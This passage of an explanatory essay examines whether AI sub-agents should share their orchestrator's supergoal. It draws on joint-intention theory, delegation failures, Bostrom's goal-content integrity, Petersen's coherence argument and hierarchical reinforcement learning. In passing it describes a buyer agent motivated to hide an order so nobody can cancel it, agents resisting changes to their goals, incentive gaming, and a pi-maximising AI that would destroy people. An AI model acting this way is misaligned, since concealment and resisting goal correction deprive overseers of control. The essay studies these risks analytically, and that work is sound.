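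Under this definition, if one party doubts the other's goals, mutual belief fails and there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. An originating agent that doubts its sub-agent therefore cannot have a joint goal with it, even if the sub-agent's goals are sound. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) relaxes the requirement on timing. Agents don't have to act simultaneously, so each needs the relevant beliefs only when it carries out its own part. The buyer can place its order in May and the coordinating agent can send the trucks in June, as long as each believes that the other will do its part.

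### Five vaccine buyers

The arrangements differ in three situations. In the original one, the clinics have no freezers, and the buyer knows it. In the second, the coordinating agent drops its goal of vaccinating people and decides to spend the $60,000 on clean water. In the third, the buyer learns that no vaccine can arrive by the end of June, while the coordinating agent is still paying nurses to wait for it.

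A joint persistent goal must be something the agents either achieve or don't, so the joint goal in the table is to vaccinate at least 9,000 children by the end of June.

| The buyer | No freezers | Money now for clean water | No vaccine can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a copy of the goal | Takes Offer B | Still tries to buy vaccine | Has no reason to report it |
| Learns what the coordinating agent wants | Takes Offer B once it has learned what the doses are for | Buys no vaccine | Reports it, to save the wages |
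| Receives the same payoff per vaccinated child | Takes Offer B | Still tries to buy vaccine unless the payoff changes | Has no reason to report it unless wages affect the payoff |
| Knows the purpose but doesn't care | Takes Offer A | Follows the new order | Reports it only if its orders require this |
| Holds a joint goal | Takes Offer B | Continues until both agree that the reason has lapsed | Has to report it |

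The copy does surprisingly badly in the last column because a report does nothing for the supergoal once no vaccine can arrive in time. The nurses' wages were never part of the goal the buyer received, so it isn't hiding anything when it doesn't report. A buyer that aims at everything the coordinating agent wants does care about the wages, at least once it learns that the coordinating agent would rather keep the money.

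In the clean-water column, the joint goal also binds the coordinating agent, which its designers may not want. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody can leave a shared activity without the others' consent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many find this too strong. The agents can avoid the problem by agreeing to pursue the campaign only as long as the coordinating agent wants it, because the definition lets both stop once they mutually believe that the reason for the goal is gone.

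### Where the transfer can fail

Each of these buyers assumes that it received the goal intact. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides handing over a goal into three steps, any of which can go wrong. The originating agent has to identify its goal, convey it, and rely on the receiving agent to translate it into the right actions. The paper is about people delegating to AI systems, but an AI that delegates to another faces the same steps.

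The originating agent can fail to identify its goal correctly by leaving out something it cares about. Korinek and Balwit describe Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. The coordinating agent could make a similar mistake if its wording of the goal counted children who had already had the vaccine, and a sub-agent with a perfect copy of that goal would inherit the mistake.

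In their example of a failure in conveying, Tim tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. He means his brother, listed as Jonathan, but the assistant wakes Tim's boss. They wrote this in 2022, and a current language model that could see the time and the contact list would probably ask which person he meant. Translation into action fails when Ted, who wants to screen job applicants without racial bias, removes race from the data. His system still picks up the bias through names, addresses and schools.

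A sub-agent has to learn a goal and then come to pursue it, which Korinek and Balwit's scheme treats as a single step of conveying the goal. The indifferent buyer knows the goal but doesn't pursue it, and asking it about the purpose of its order wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would answer correctly. Korinek and Balwit also note that when a sub-agent learns by observation, working out the goal and conveying it can happen together, so the originating agent may not have to state the goal at all.

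### Parts whose goals depend on the whole

Examining one part of an AI system sometimes isn't enough to tell what goal it has, or whether the larger system's goal was successfully transferred to it. Suppose a vaccine-buying sub-agent contains a routine that proposes orders, and every proposal begins with a phone call to a clinic that isn't needed to buy the vaccine. The routine does its job badly if the larger system aims to save staff time, but well if the aim is to let clinics know when to expect a delivery, even though nothing in the routine's code mentions deliveries.

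The routine's code is the same in both cases, so to find out what it is for, an inspector has to look at what calls it, what happens to its output, and how the rest of the system evaluates the result. Even then, several goals may fit the evidence. An odd step may be a defect, or the system may have reviewed it and kept it on purpose. A part can therefore serve a supergoal reliably without containing any trace of it, and its reliability doesn't show that it would follow the supergoal if its role changed.

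Even if every part holds the supergoal, the whole might not pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses to argue that groups can have minds of their own. Three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails only one criterion, and each names a different one, so all three are against taking it. But for each criterion, two of the three think the train passes. If the group votes on each criterion separately and takes the train because it passes all three, it will do something that every member opposes.

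*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that groups of AI agents, such as fully automated corporations, may have different motivations from their members.

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* claims that there is no good mathematical way to describe agents made of agents. The piece, written as a conversation with the language model Claude, sets three requirements for such mathematics. It should use the same type of object at every level, so that a company and its employees are both agents. It should be able to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency while its parts lose it. And its objects should represent something like goals and beliefs.

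Existing theories meet some of these requirements. A model of voting takes in agents and produces a contract, which is not an agent. Game theory represents preferences well but usually treats players and coalitions as different types of object, as Claude points out in the conversation. Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, suit actions better than goals. Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, a theory that tries to express everything an agent does in terms of beliefs.

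One commenter asked whether what mattered most was simply that the agents at the top of the hierarchy had the right goals. Kulveit replied that the whole is not necessarily more powerful than its parts, citing a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own but not much. The commenter also doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since economics and psychology use it for parts of complex systems but rarely for the whole.

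A later attempt, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), represents agents as probability distributions and combines them by log-pooling, which takes a weighted product of the distributions. It shows how to split one agent into any fixed number of sub-agents that combine to give back the original. It leaves a fully recursive theory, which would work the same way at every level, to future work. Until one exists, designers who give every sub-agent the supergoal have no general result showing that the whole system will pursue it.

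### Which arrangements share a supergoal

A sub-agent shares a supergoal if both the supergoal and the task guide its choices. One test is to give the clinics freezers, because a buyer that shares the supergoal will then switch from Offer B to Offer A.

A sub-agent given a copy of the goal passes this test, as long as any reference in the goal to its holder still means the originating agent. A sub-agent that learns what the originating agent wants also passes, but only to the extent that it has learned this. Its own supergoal is to serve the originating agent, and vaccinating children matters to it only because the originating agent wants that. Learning is therefore a looser form of sharing than copying, but it works better when the stated goal was wrong or incomplete.

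A sub-agent does not share an AI's goal just because it knows the purpose of its task, even if it can explain that purpose well. A sub-agent that receives the same payoffs as the AI shares the goal only if those payoffs depend on the outcome itself and it actually bases its choices on them.

Having a joint goal counts as sharing a goal in this sense when the joint goal is the supergoal. Agents can also be fully committed to a joint subgoal for unrelated reasons, as when legislators from rival parties pass a law together while rejecting each other's motives. A coordinating agent and a buyer whose joint goal was to get 10,000 cheap doses would keep each other informed and finish the job together, but most of the vaccine would still spoil.

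## The argument for sharing supergoals

A sub-agent that holds the supergoal can respond sensibly when its instructions turn out to be wrong or incomplete. The argument for building sub-agents this way, reconstructed here from several sources, has five premises:

1. Instructions leave out cases that matter.
2. A sub-agent will meet some of these cases and cannot always ask what to do.
3. A capable sub-agent that holds the supergoal will handle them as the originating agent would wish.
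4. Agents with the same supergoal have no reason to work against each other.
5. The originating agent can pass its supergoal on accurately.

If all five are true, a sub-agent that shares the supergoal will do better than one with a narrow instruction whenever the instruction falls short, and sharing will cause no new conflicts.

### Instructions leave cases out

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what the parties should do in every possible situation. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), perfect alignment would in theory require such a contract, but nobody can write one for an AI system. Real applications involve too many situations to list, and human values are hard to turn into a formula for reward. Hadfield-Menell (2018) makes a similar point about reward functions in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A reward function gives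 a value to every combination of situation and action, and designers often can't avoid getting some of those values wrong.

An AI that delegates may foresee more cases than a person would, but it faces the same problem. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts could affect the vaccine errand, such as whether a road is open or a clinic has power. Those facts can combine in more than a million ways.

The coordinating agent could write a better instruction, but each improvement brings the instruction closer to the supergoal. One clause can cover many situations. If the agent had ordered as many doses as $60,000 would buy, counting only those that would keep in the clinics, a buyer with no interest in vaccination would have taken Offer B. But the order also needs a deadline if a supplier of good vaccine can deliver only in July, and it has to count children instead of doses if some vaccines take two doses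 to work.

Designers don't have to build a different kind of buyer, though. If an omitted case comes up on one errand in a hundred and wastes $60,000 each time, the average loss is $600 an errand. Adding a clause to the instructions, or accepting an occasional loss, may be cheaper than building a new buyer.

Hadfield-Menell's paper suggests another remedy. Human contracts are incomplete too, but culture and law supply terms that nobody wrote down. For example, a person hired to buy vaccine hardly needs to be told that it must not spoil. The paper proposes research on AI that can draw on this background as people do. A sub-agent with that ability could fill many gaps without sharing anyone's supergoal, and would probably have avoided Offer A. Culture and law help less with choices specific to one campaign, such as whether to take 5,000 doses in June or 9,000 in July.

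Neither remedy works if the originating agent can't conceive of the missing case. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines people who serve ants, as an analogy for superintelligent AI that serves people. In one scenario, the people do tasks that ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the colonies, the people know nothing about disease and carry on with their tasks. In another, they identify the fungus responsible but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can turn infected ants away from a colony but can't make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

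No ant could have added the missing clause. But an orchestrator may be as capable as its sub-agents, so most delegation between AI systems is probably far from this extreme.

### When a sub-agent can ask

The vaccine buyer could have asked the coordinating agent about spoilage before buying. The purchase didn't have to happen within seconds, so asking would have done little harm and saved most of the vaccine.

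*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to decide which questions a sub-agent should pass back. It borrows the idea of residual control rights from contract theory, where they determine who decides matters the contract doesn't cover. An agent would keep decisions it must make very fast, such as swerving to avoid a collision, and routine ones with clear measures and limited risk. It would also keep those that need heavy computation or depend on information only it can see. People would keep long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgements, and anything with serious or irreversible safety risks. An unsure agent would hand the decision to a person early enough for that person to understand it.

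This works only if the sub-agent notices that it has something to ask. The narrow buyer sees nothing to ask about, because its order is clear and both offers satisfy it. It has to know what the doses are for to see that spoilage matters, and it needs a reason to bring up the problem. Wanting children vaccinated would give it a reason, but so would a standing order to report anything that seems to defeat the purpose of a task.

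Sub-agents may also ask more questions than a person can answer. Miehling and colleagues argue that people alone can't monitor agents at the speed and scale developers intend. If 200 sub-agents each ask one question an hour and a person takes a minute to answer each, that person gets 200 minutes of work every hour. An orchestrator that answers in five seconds would need less than 17 minutes. The number of questions is therefore a stronger reason to share goals when a person supervises the sub-agents than when an AI does. With an AI orchestrator, the harder cases are lost connections, split-second decisions and questions a sub-agent doesn't know to ask. Miehling and colleagues also warn that many small decisions, each too minor to refer to anyone, can add up to a large risk.

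### Long chains of delegation

Sub-agents can delegate too. Miehling and colleagues distinguish the freedom to choose how to reach a goal from the freedom to choose the goal. Two agents that each have only the first kind can together have some of the second, because one sets the goal that the other works towards. The researchers argue that the original task influences the subgoals less as the chain of delegation grows longer, though it still partly constrains the overall result. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure the effect.

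A simple model shows how fast the influence could fade. Suppose each handover has a 95% chance of producing a subgoal that still serves the original task, and a chain never recovers once a subgoal goes wrong. The chance that the work still serves the original task is then about 60% after ten handovers and 36% after twenty.

In this model, each agent checks its work only against the order it received. If every agent also had the original supergoal, the twentieth agent could compare its order with that goal and catch a mistake made at the third handover. This helps only if every agent receives the supergoal in its original form, because a supergoal that each agent restates for the next can drift just as the orders do.

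Adding another agent to watch the subgoals doesn't solve the problem by itself because, as Miehling and colleagues point out, someone would then have to monitor that agent too.

### Handling new cases as the originating agent would wish

Detailed rules can keep a sub-agent aligned, but they make it less able to cope with surprises. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between alignment and "variety", a term from cybernetics for the range of disturbances a system can deal with. If a delivery company fixed every turn of its drivers' routes, the drivers would be obedient but couldn't get round a closed road. A driver who wanted what the company wants could find another way, or hold the parcels back if the detour cost more than the delivery was worth. Sharing the goal might therefore avoid part of the trade-off, because the sub-agent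 would need fewer rules.

Chin and colleagues also warn that greater variety can change what an agent wants. People who become richer often start to pursue things that used to be out of their reach. A sub-agent with enough freedom to serve the supergoal in new ways might not keep it as a goal.

Having the right goal doesn't give a sub-agent the facts it needs either. Chin and colleagues describe a chef who salts the food without knowing that an assistant already salted it while preparing it. Both presumably want a good meal. Similarly, a vaccine buyer with exactly the right goal might wrongly choose Offer B because it thinks the clinics have no freezers, when the coordinating agent has just found some. Better communication would prevent this, but a sub-agent that can't ask questions usually can't receive such news.

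The question of what the originating agent would want may sometimes have no answer. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a council of people tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as people do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers start working to make this possible. Conitzer doubts that the question means anything, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be the same kind of creature.

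The vaccine errand doesn't raise this difficulty, because the coordinating agent understands freezers and can say afterwards which offer it would have chosen. A sub-agent can most reliably judge what the originating agent would want when the two have similar concepts, but that is also when written instructions work best. The ant scenarios show how badly instructions can fail, but not that sharing a goal would work better.

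### Conflict between agents that share a goal

Two agents with the same supergoal agree on the value of every outcome. If they also assign the same probabilities to outcomes, they rank every plan in the same order, and neither gains by obstructing the other.

Agents with the same goals can still come into conflict if their beliefs differ. Suppose the vaccine buyer wrongly believes that the clinics have freezers, so it expects 99% of the doses from Offer A to stay usable. A colleague with the same supergoal knows that only 20% will.

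| | Buyer's estimate | Colleague's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Usable doses from Offer A | 9,900 | 2,000 |
| Usable doses from Offer B | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Preferred offer | A | B |
| Vaccinations lost if the other agent gets its way | 400 | 7,500 |

If the colleague tries to cancel Offer A, the buyer will resist because it believes cancelling would leave 400 children without vaccine. It has a motive to place the order early, or to hide it until nobody can stop it. The more the buyer cares about the children, the stronger this motive becomes. An indifferent buyer instructed to defer to its colleague would cancel.

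Evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, though, and the shared goal gives both agents a reason to look for it. Suppose the buyer is 97% sure about the freezers. It expects 99% of Offer A's doses to stay usable if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. That averages 9,663 usable doses, still more than Offer B. If the buyer phones the clinics first and then picks the better offer, the average rises by 225 doses to 9,888. Two agents with different supergoals could agree about the freezers after the same call and still want different things.

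A buyer that is completely certain gains nothing from the call, and a buyer that distrusts its colleague may ignore what the colleague reports. The premise should therefore be that agents with the same supergoal have no reason to work against each other when they also agree on the facts.

Agents can also work against each other because each has only part of the goal. Chin and colleagues describe two managers at a company, one who lays off staff to cut costs and one who hires staff to raise output. Each serves one of the company's goals, but together they mostly produce turnover. If both shared the company's whole goal and knew what the other was doing, they would have a reason to agree on how many people to employ.

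Agents can sometimes cooperate without sharing a goal, as in the example of the graduate student in rocket research. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, and designers might use incentives to align goals in this way. But incentives depend on measurements. For example, a driver who earns a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address can scan the parcels and keep them.

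In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns more generally about cooperation that is only a means to another goal. An AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi might treat people well while this gets it more digits, but it would stop at once if it found that destroying them would get it more. An AI that valued people's welfare for its own sake would have no such reason to turn on them.

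### Subsystems and sub-entities

How easily an originating agent can pass on its goal depends on what receives it. Chin and colleagues use "entity" for anything that can set goals and "system" for what an entity uses to achieve them. A truck's brakes are a subsystem because they serve a purpose but don't set goals, while the driver is a sub-entity with goals of his own. The company that employs him can influence him with rules and pay but can't change his goals at will, whereas an entity can freely choose the goals of its own subsystems.

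The transfer is therefore easiest for the parts of a system that need it least. Brakes do exactly what their designers chose, but their work rarely requires a judgment about what the company would want. The driver's work does, and the transfer is harder for him because he already has other goals.

An AI sub-agent can resemble either. Chin and colleagues count the more autonomous AI systems as entities as well as systems. An originating agent may be able to directly choose the goal of a sub-agent it builds from scratch. If it hires an existing sub-agent, it can describe the supergoal and offer incentives, but the sub-agent may keep pursuing a different goal. Even a perfect transfer would carry over any errors in the supergoal, and some sub-agents may be too limited to hold it.

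### Goal-content integrity

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if its future self still has that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. He calls this goal-content integrity. If somebody rewrote the coordinating agent to care only about clean water, thousands of children might go without vaccine, which is a bad result judged by its current goal. The argument covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

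Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping any particular program running. Programs could copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds, so a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggests dividing such a population into "teleological threads" by the final values the programs serve.

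This idea also applies to delegation. A sub-agent with the coordinating agent's supergoal would belong to the same thread, and the coordinating agent would have much the same reason to give the sub-agent that goal as to retain it.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its own final goals after all:

- It wants others to trust it, so it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets them check that it has.
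- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion.
- Part of its goal costs more to store or process than it is worth, because that part will hardly ever affect a decision.

Because a supergoal takes up storage, an originating agent also has a reason to share only a shortened version, since a sub-agent with a small task will rarely need all of it.

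Goal-content integrity gives an AI a reason to pass its goal on to a sub-agent, but not a way to do so. It also gives the sub-agent a reason to protect whatever goal it received, even a faulty copy.

### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen suggests that an AI might come to share its makers' goals by working out its own. He is responding to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warns that a highly intelligent AI built to make paperclips might turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen builds most of his argument from claims he thinks Bostrom accepts.

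He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even an AI told to "maximise paperclips" would have to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. Programmers can't answer every such question beforehand, so the AI has to learn what its goal is.

Learning a final goal seems impossible at first, because an agent can learn only if it has a standard for judging when it has gone wrong. If it judges its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, any change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

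His solution is to use coherence as the standard, which he considers too formal to be a goal itself. The agent fills in a vague goal so that its parts fit with each other and with the agent's beliefs. A goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to change, and so does a goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist.

Petersen then argues that an agent has to be coherent over time. He uses the case of Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of a character invented by Derek Parfit. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. Street describes her as at war with herself. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent needs goals that its future selves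 will share.

An AI's future selves are hard to tell apart from its descendants, because software can be copied and divided. Petersen uses "successor" for both if they belong to the same teleological thread. A coherent AI therefore gives its successors its own goals.

Petersen then applies the argument backward, a step he calls his own addition. If the AI aims its successors at its goals, it must recognize that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. Learning their goals is "at least highly relevant to" learning its own, and "maybe the same thing". The AI can guess why people want paperclips, so it will make useful ones and leave people alive to use them.

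The designer's own goals could still be harmful. She might, for example, want to turn everyone into paperclips as revenge on a former boss. Petersen replies that the designer has predecessors too, and that the AI will find no sharp line between her goals and other people's, so it will have to look for coherence among everyone's goals. He thinks ethical reasoning may be just this search for coherence.

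Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AI will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument depends on six claims, five from Bostrom and one of his own. Each may be plausible, but all six must be true for the argument to work. As a rough illustration, if they were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 82% to give 30% overall.

Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the AI might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and people would still be in serious trouble. In a footnote in *Machines learning values* (2020), he describes the comfort offered by his earlier argument as "pretty cold".

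### From being aimed to sharing the aim

The backward step matters most for delegation, because a sub-agent's predecessors include the agent that built it. If the step is sound, a sub-agent given a vague order will look for the order's purpose and adopt that purpose.

However, an agent's reason for giving its goals to its successors isn't a reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A coordinating agent that wants children vaccinated should give its successors the same goal, because what they do will affect how many children get vaccinated. A buyer that wants only cheap doses has no similar reason to adopt the coordinating agent's goal, since doing so would make it pay more. Goal-content integrity, the principle that supports passing goals to successors, gives a sub-agent that already has a definite goal a reason to keep it rather than adopt its predecessor's.

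Petersen could answer that an agent still learning its goal has no definite goal to protect. The maker's purpose is then good evidence of what a vague order meant, which makes it "highly relevant". But this evidence guides an agent's choices only if the agent already wants to do what its maker meant. A daughter can learn that her parents raised her to run the family shop, understand exactly why, and coherently plan to become a musician instead.

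Coherence also allows goals that nobody intended. An AI could decide that tiny, useless clips count as paperclips, which is consistent and makes its goal easier to achieve. Petersen's 2020 paper discusses this kind of danger as "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. An example is someone who can't reach the grapes and decides they never wanted them. An AI that can revise its own goals may similarly drift towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

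The same paper discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI comes to share an aim by learning it. Designers give the AI the fixed goal of realising the values described in a sealed envelope. Like the robot that made paperclips and staples, it has to learn what its fixed goal requires, so when it discovers what the writer wanted, it discovers its own goal. This works because the designers built in the connection, which coherence alone didn't produce.

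In the vaccine errand, the order for 10,000 doses as cheaply as possible is fairly precise, so it may fall under Petersen's exception for simple goals. A buyer that had to learn only what its order meant would then not need to investigate further. But a buyer whose fixed goal was to achieve whatever the order was for would still have a reason to find out about the children.

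## Rewarding the part and rewarding the whole

Designers who train a sub-agent have to specify exactly what earns it a reward, so they can't be vague about whether its goal is a narrow instruction or a shared supergoal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, it learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible.

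A vaccine buyer that learned this way could be rewarded for buying cheap doses or for getting children vaccinated. Rewarding a part for its own task usually makes learning easier, but rewarding it for the whole system's result avoids mistakes like Offer A. Much of the research is about finding a reward that does both.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) built a hierarchy modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-managers directly below it and rewards or punishes them, and its own manager does the same to it. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

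Their first rule, "reward hiding", is that a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that doesn't carry out the order gets nothing, even if it achieves what the manager needed. Under this rule, a vaccine buyer gets its full reward for taking Offer A and none for taking Offer B.

The second rule, "information hiding", leaves each level with less to learn. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager has received, and a manager doesn't know how those below it carry out their orders.

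Reward hiding lets sub-managers learn useful skills before their managers have learned which tasks are worth setting. Early in training, the system may never have reached its main goal, and many of the managers' orders are mistaken. If sub-managers were rewarded only when the whole system succeeded, they would have almost nothing to learn from.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a 32-by-32 maze with a hidden goal. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to single squares. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search of the current one. Dayan and Hinton compared this system with ordinary Q-learning, which learns how good each action is in each situation.

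The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on orders that its lower levels could not carry out, but it later learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. The same thing happened when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but its lower levels had already learned to navigate the maze, while the ordinary learner had concentrated on one target. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune the programs and advised caution in interpreting the results.

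A manager in this system learned from an attempt only if everyone below it had obeyed. Otherwise it could credit its order with a success that came from disobedience. A coordinating agent would make this mistake if it told the buyer to get the cheapest doses, the buyer quietly took Offer B instead, and the agent credited the good result to its instruction.

Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that hiding the higher goal also has a drawback, since a sub-manager that knew its manager's own task could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every sub-manager had to take the higher tasks into account, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, so dividing the work would save no effort.

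They also describe a 1992 study by Jameson that tested both kinds of reward on a pole-balancing task. In one version, a high-level agent gave commands and a low-level agent was rewarded for following them closely. In the other, both agents received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to keep the pole upright for long periods, so either kind of reward can work with only two agents and a simple task.

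AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a later proof that Q-learning reaches the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. The proof is about learning the tasks, so a level could still learn the correct solution to a badly chosen task.

### The two-door example

Thomas Dietterich gave the difference between doing each task well and doing the whole job well a precise definition. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a job into subtasks and specifies when each one ends and how good each ending is. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for the result:

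- A policy is recursively optimal if each part does its own subtask as well as possible, given how the parts below it behave.
- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward on the whole job that any policy within the hierarchy can earn.

He illustrates the difference with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room. One subtask is to leave the room, and the other is to get from the door to the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The distances below are invented.

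| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 2 | 4 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

If the first subtask is "leave the room quickly", the robot takes the near door and needs 12 steps to reach the goal. This policy is recursively optimal because the robot takes the shortest way out of the room and then the shortest way from that door to the goal. If the part that leaves the room shares the goal of the whole job, the robot takes the far door. Leaving the room then takes two more steps, but the rest of the route takes seven fewer, so the total falls to 7 steps and the policy is hierarchically optimal.

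Dietterich notes that the two standards can differ only when a subtask can end in more than one way. With a single door, the fastest way out would also be the best. Earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem because they had studied subtasks that could end in only one way. The vaccine order can end in a delivery that keeps or one that spoils, and both satisfy the order equally well.

A programmer can fix the robot's choice without giving the first part the whole goal. The programmer only has to give each door a value that reflects the steps still to come, −10 for the near door and −3 for the far one. Leaving by the near door then scores −2 − 10 = −12, and leaving by the far door scores −4 − 3 = −7. The first part still deals only with leaving the room, but now it picks the far door. The coordinating agent could do the same by telling the buyer to count each dose from Offer A as a fifth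 of a dose.

Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin for finding these values. It starts with guesses, works out the best policy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It always ends with a hierarchically optimal policy, but it can take as long as solving the undivided problem. In his own experiments, Dietterich relied on the programmer's judgement instead, giving good endings a value of 0 and all others a fixed penalty such as −100.

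The door values can also go out of date. Suppose the goal moves, so that it is now 3 steps from the near door and 10 from the far door. A part that shares the goal and knows about the move takes the near door and finishes in 5 steps, and so does a part that simply leaves quickly. A part that still uses the old door values takes the far door and needs 14 steps.

Even the conditions for ending a subtask are easy to get wrong. Dietterich considers a robot that can also move west and whose second subtask ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room. It then leaves again to complete the first subtask, and it goes back and forth forever.

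Despite these problems, Dietterich designed MAXQ to find recursively optimal policies. A part that ignores the wider job can learn its subtask once and reuse what it learned in many jobs. It can also ignore most facts about the world, and in his experiments this made MAXQ learn much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

Designers don't have to make the same choice for every subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ programmer can add facts that matter to a particular subtask, such as the destination. A part that knows the destination can learn which exit makes the whole journey shortest, but it has to learn this for each destination. As with the door values, knowing the destination helps only if the part's reward reflects the rest of the journey.

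### The two-clinic example

The parts of a hierarchy work on successive stages of a job, but agents that work side by side can get in each other's way even when each does well by its own standards. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, give the example of rush-hour traffic. Suppose the designers want all drivers to get home quickly, and they reward each driver for a short journey. The rewards add up to exactly what the designers want, but the drivers still create a traffic jam because each one ignores the delay they cause others.

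Designers can reward a member of such a group in at least three ways. A local reward depends on what the agent itself achieves. A global reward, G, depends on what the whole group achieves, and every member receives the same amount. A difference reward depends on how much the agent adds to the group's result:

difference reward = G − (what G would be without this agent)

Suppose two agents each deliver vaccine to one of two clinics. One delivery is enough for a clinic, and G is the number of clinics supplied.

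| | Both choose the same clinic | They choose different clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward of each agent | 1 | 1 |
| Global reward, G | 1 | 2 |
| Difference reward of each agent | 0 | 1 |

When both agents choose the same clinic, neither gains by moving under the local reward, since each has made its delivery. If one clinic were slightly closer and the local reward included a small bonus for saving fuel, both would go there every time. With either of the other rewards, an agent gains 1 by moving to the empty clinic.

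Wolpert and Tumer call a set of rewards "factored" if, when one agent alone changes its action, its reward rises exactly when G rises. The global reward meets this condition trivially. The difference reward also meets it, because the amount it subtracts from G depends only on what the other agents do. When one agent alone changes its action, its difference reward and G therefore change by the same amount.

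Wolpert and Tumer call this difference reward "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never existed. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that when the values of the things the agents secure add up, as they do with clinics, an agent's reward equals the value of what that agent alone secures. When both agents supply the same clinic, neither secures anything alone, so each receives 0.

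Factored rewards score one agent's change at a time, so they can leave a group stuck. Suppose the earlier depot problem is changed so that the northern depot can serve 9,500 children and the southern one only 8,000. If both agents have chosen the southern depot and one switches alone, no children are served. Neither the global nor the difference reward gives an agent a reason to switch, although both agents would do better if they switched together.

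### Why the global reward is hard to learn from

The global reward, G, measures how the whole group did, so in a large group it gives an agent very little information about its own part. Wolpert and Tumer describe the effect of the agent's actions as "swamped" by everything else that influences G. They measure this with the ratio of how much an agent's reward varies with its own actions to how much it varies with the actions of others. The higher the ratio, the more "learnable" the reward.

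A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose 101 agents each have their own clinic to supply, and G is the number of clinics supplied. One agent is trying to learn which of two roads to take. The first always gets it to its clinic, and the second never does. The other 100 agents each succeed half the time, at random.

Taking the right road adds 1 to G, but the number of other agents that succeed varies between attempts, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent has to try each road about 200 times to see the difference clearly, with an average gap twice its standard error. With 400 other agents, it has to try each road about 800 times. With the difference reward, it needs to try each road only once, because subtracting the others' successes leaves 1 for the right road and 0 for the other.

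Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, in the worst case, methods that learn only from a global reward need a number of real-world examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. They consider this impractical for very large groups and describe methods that also use local rewards.

According to Wolpert and Tumer, more training doesn't entirely solve the problem. Even a fully trained agent may struggle to choose well, because the best action under a global reward often depends on what other agents are doing at that moment, which it may not know.

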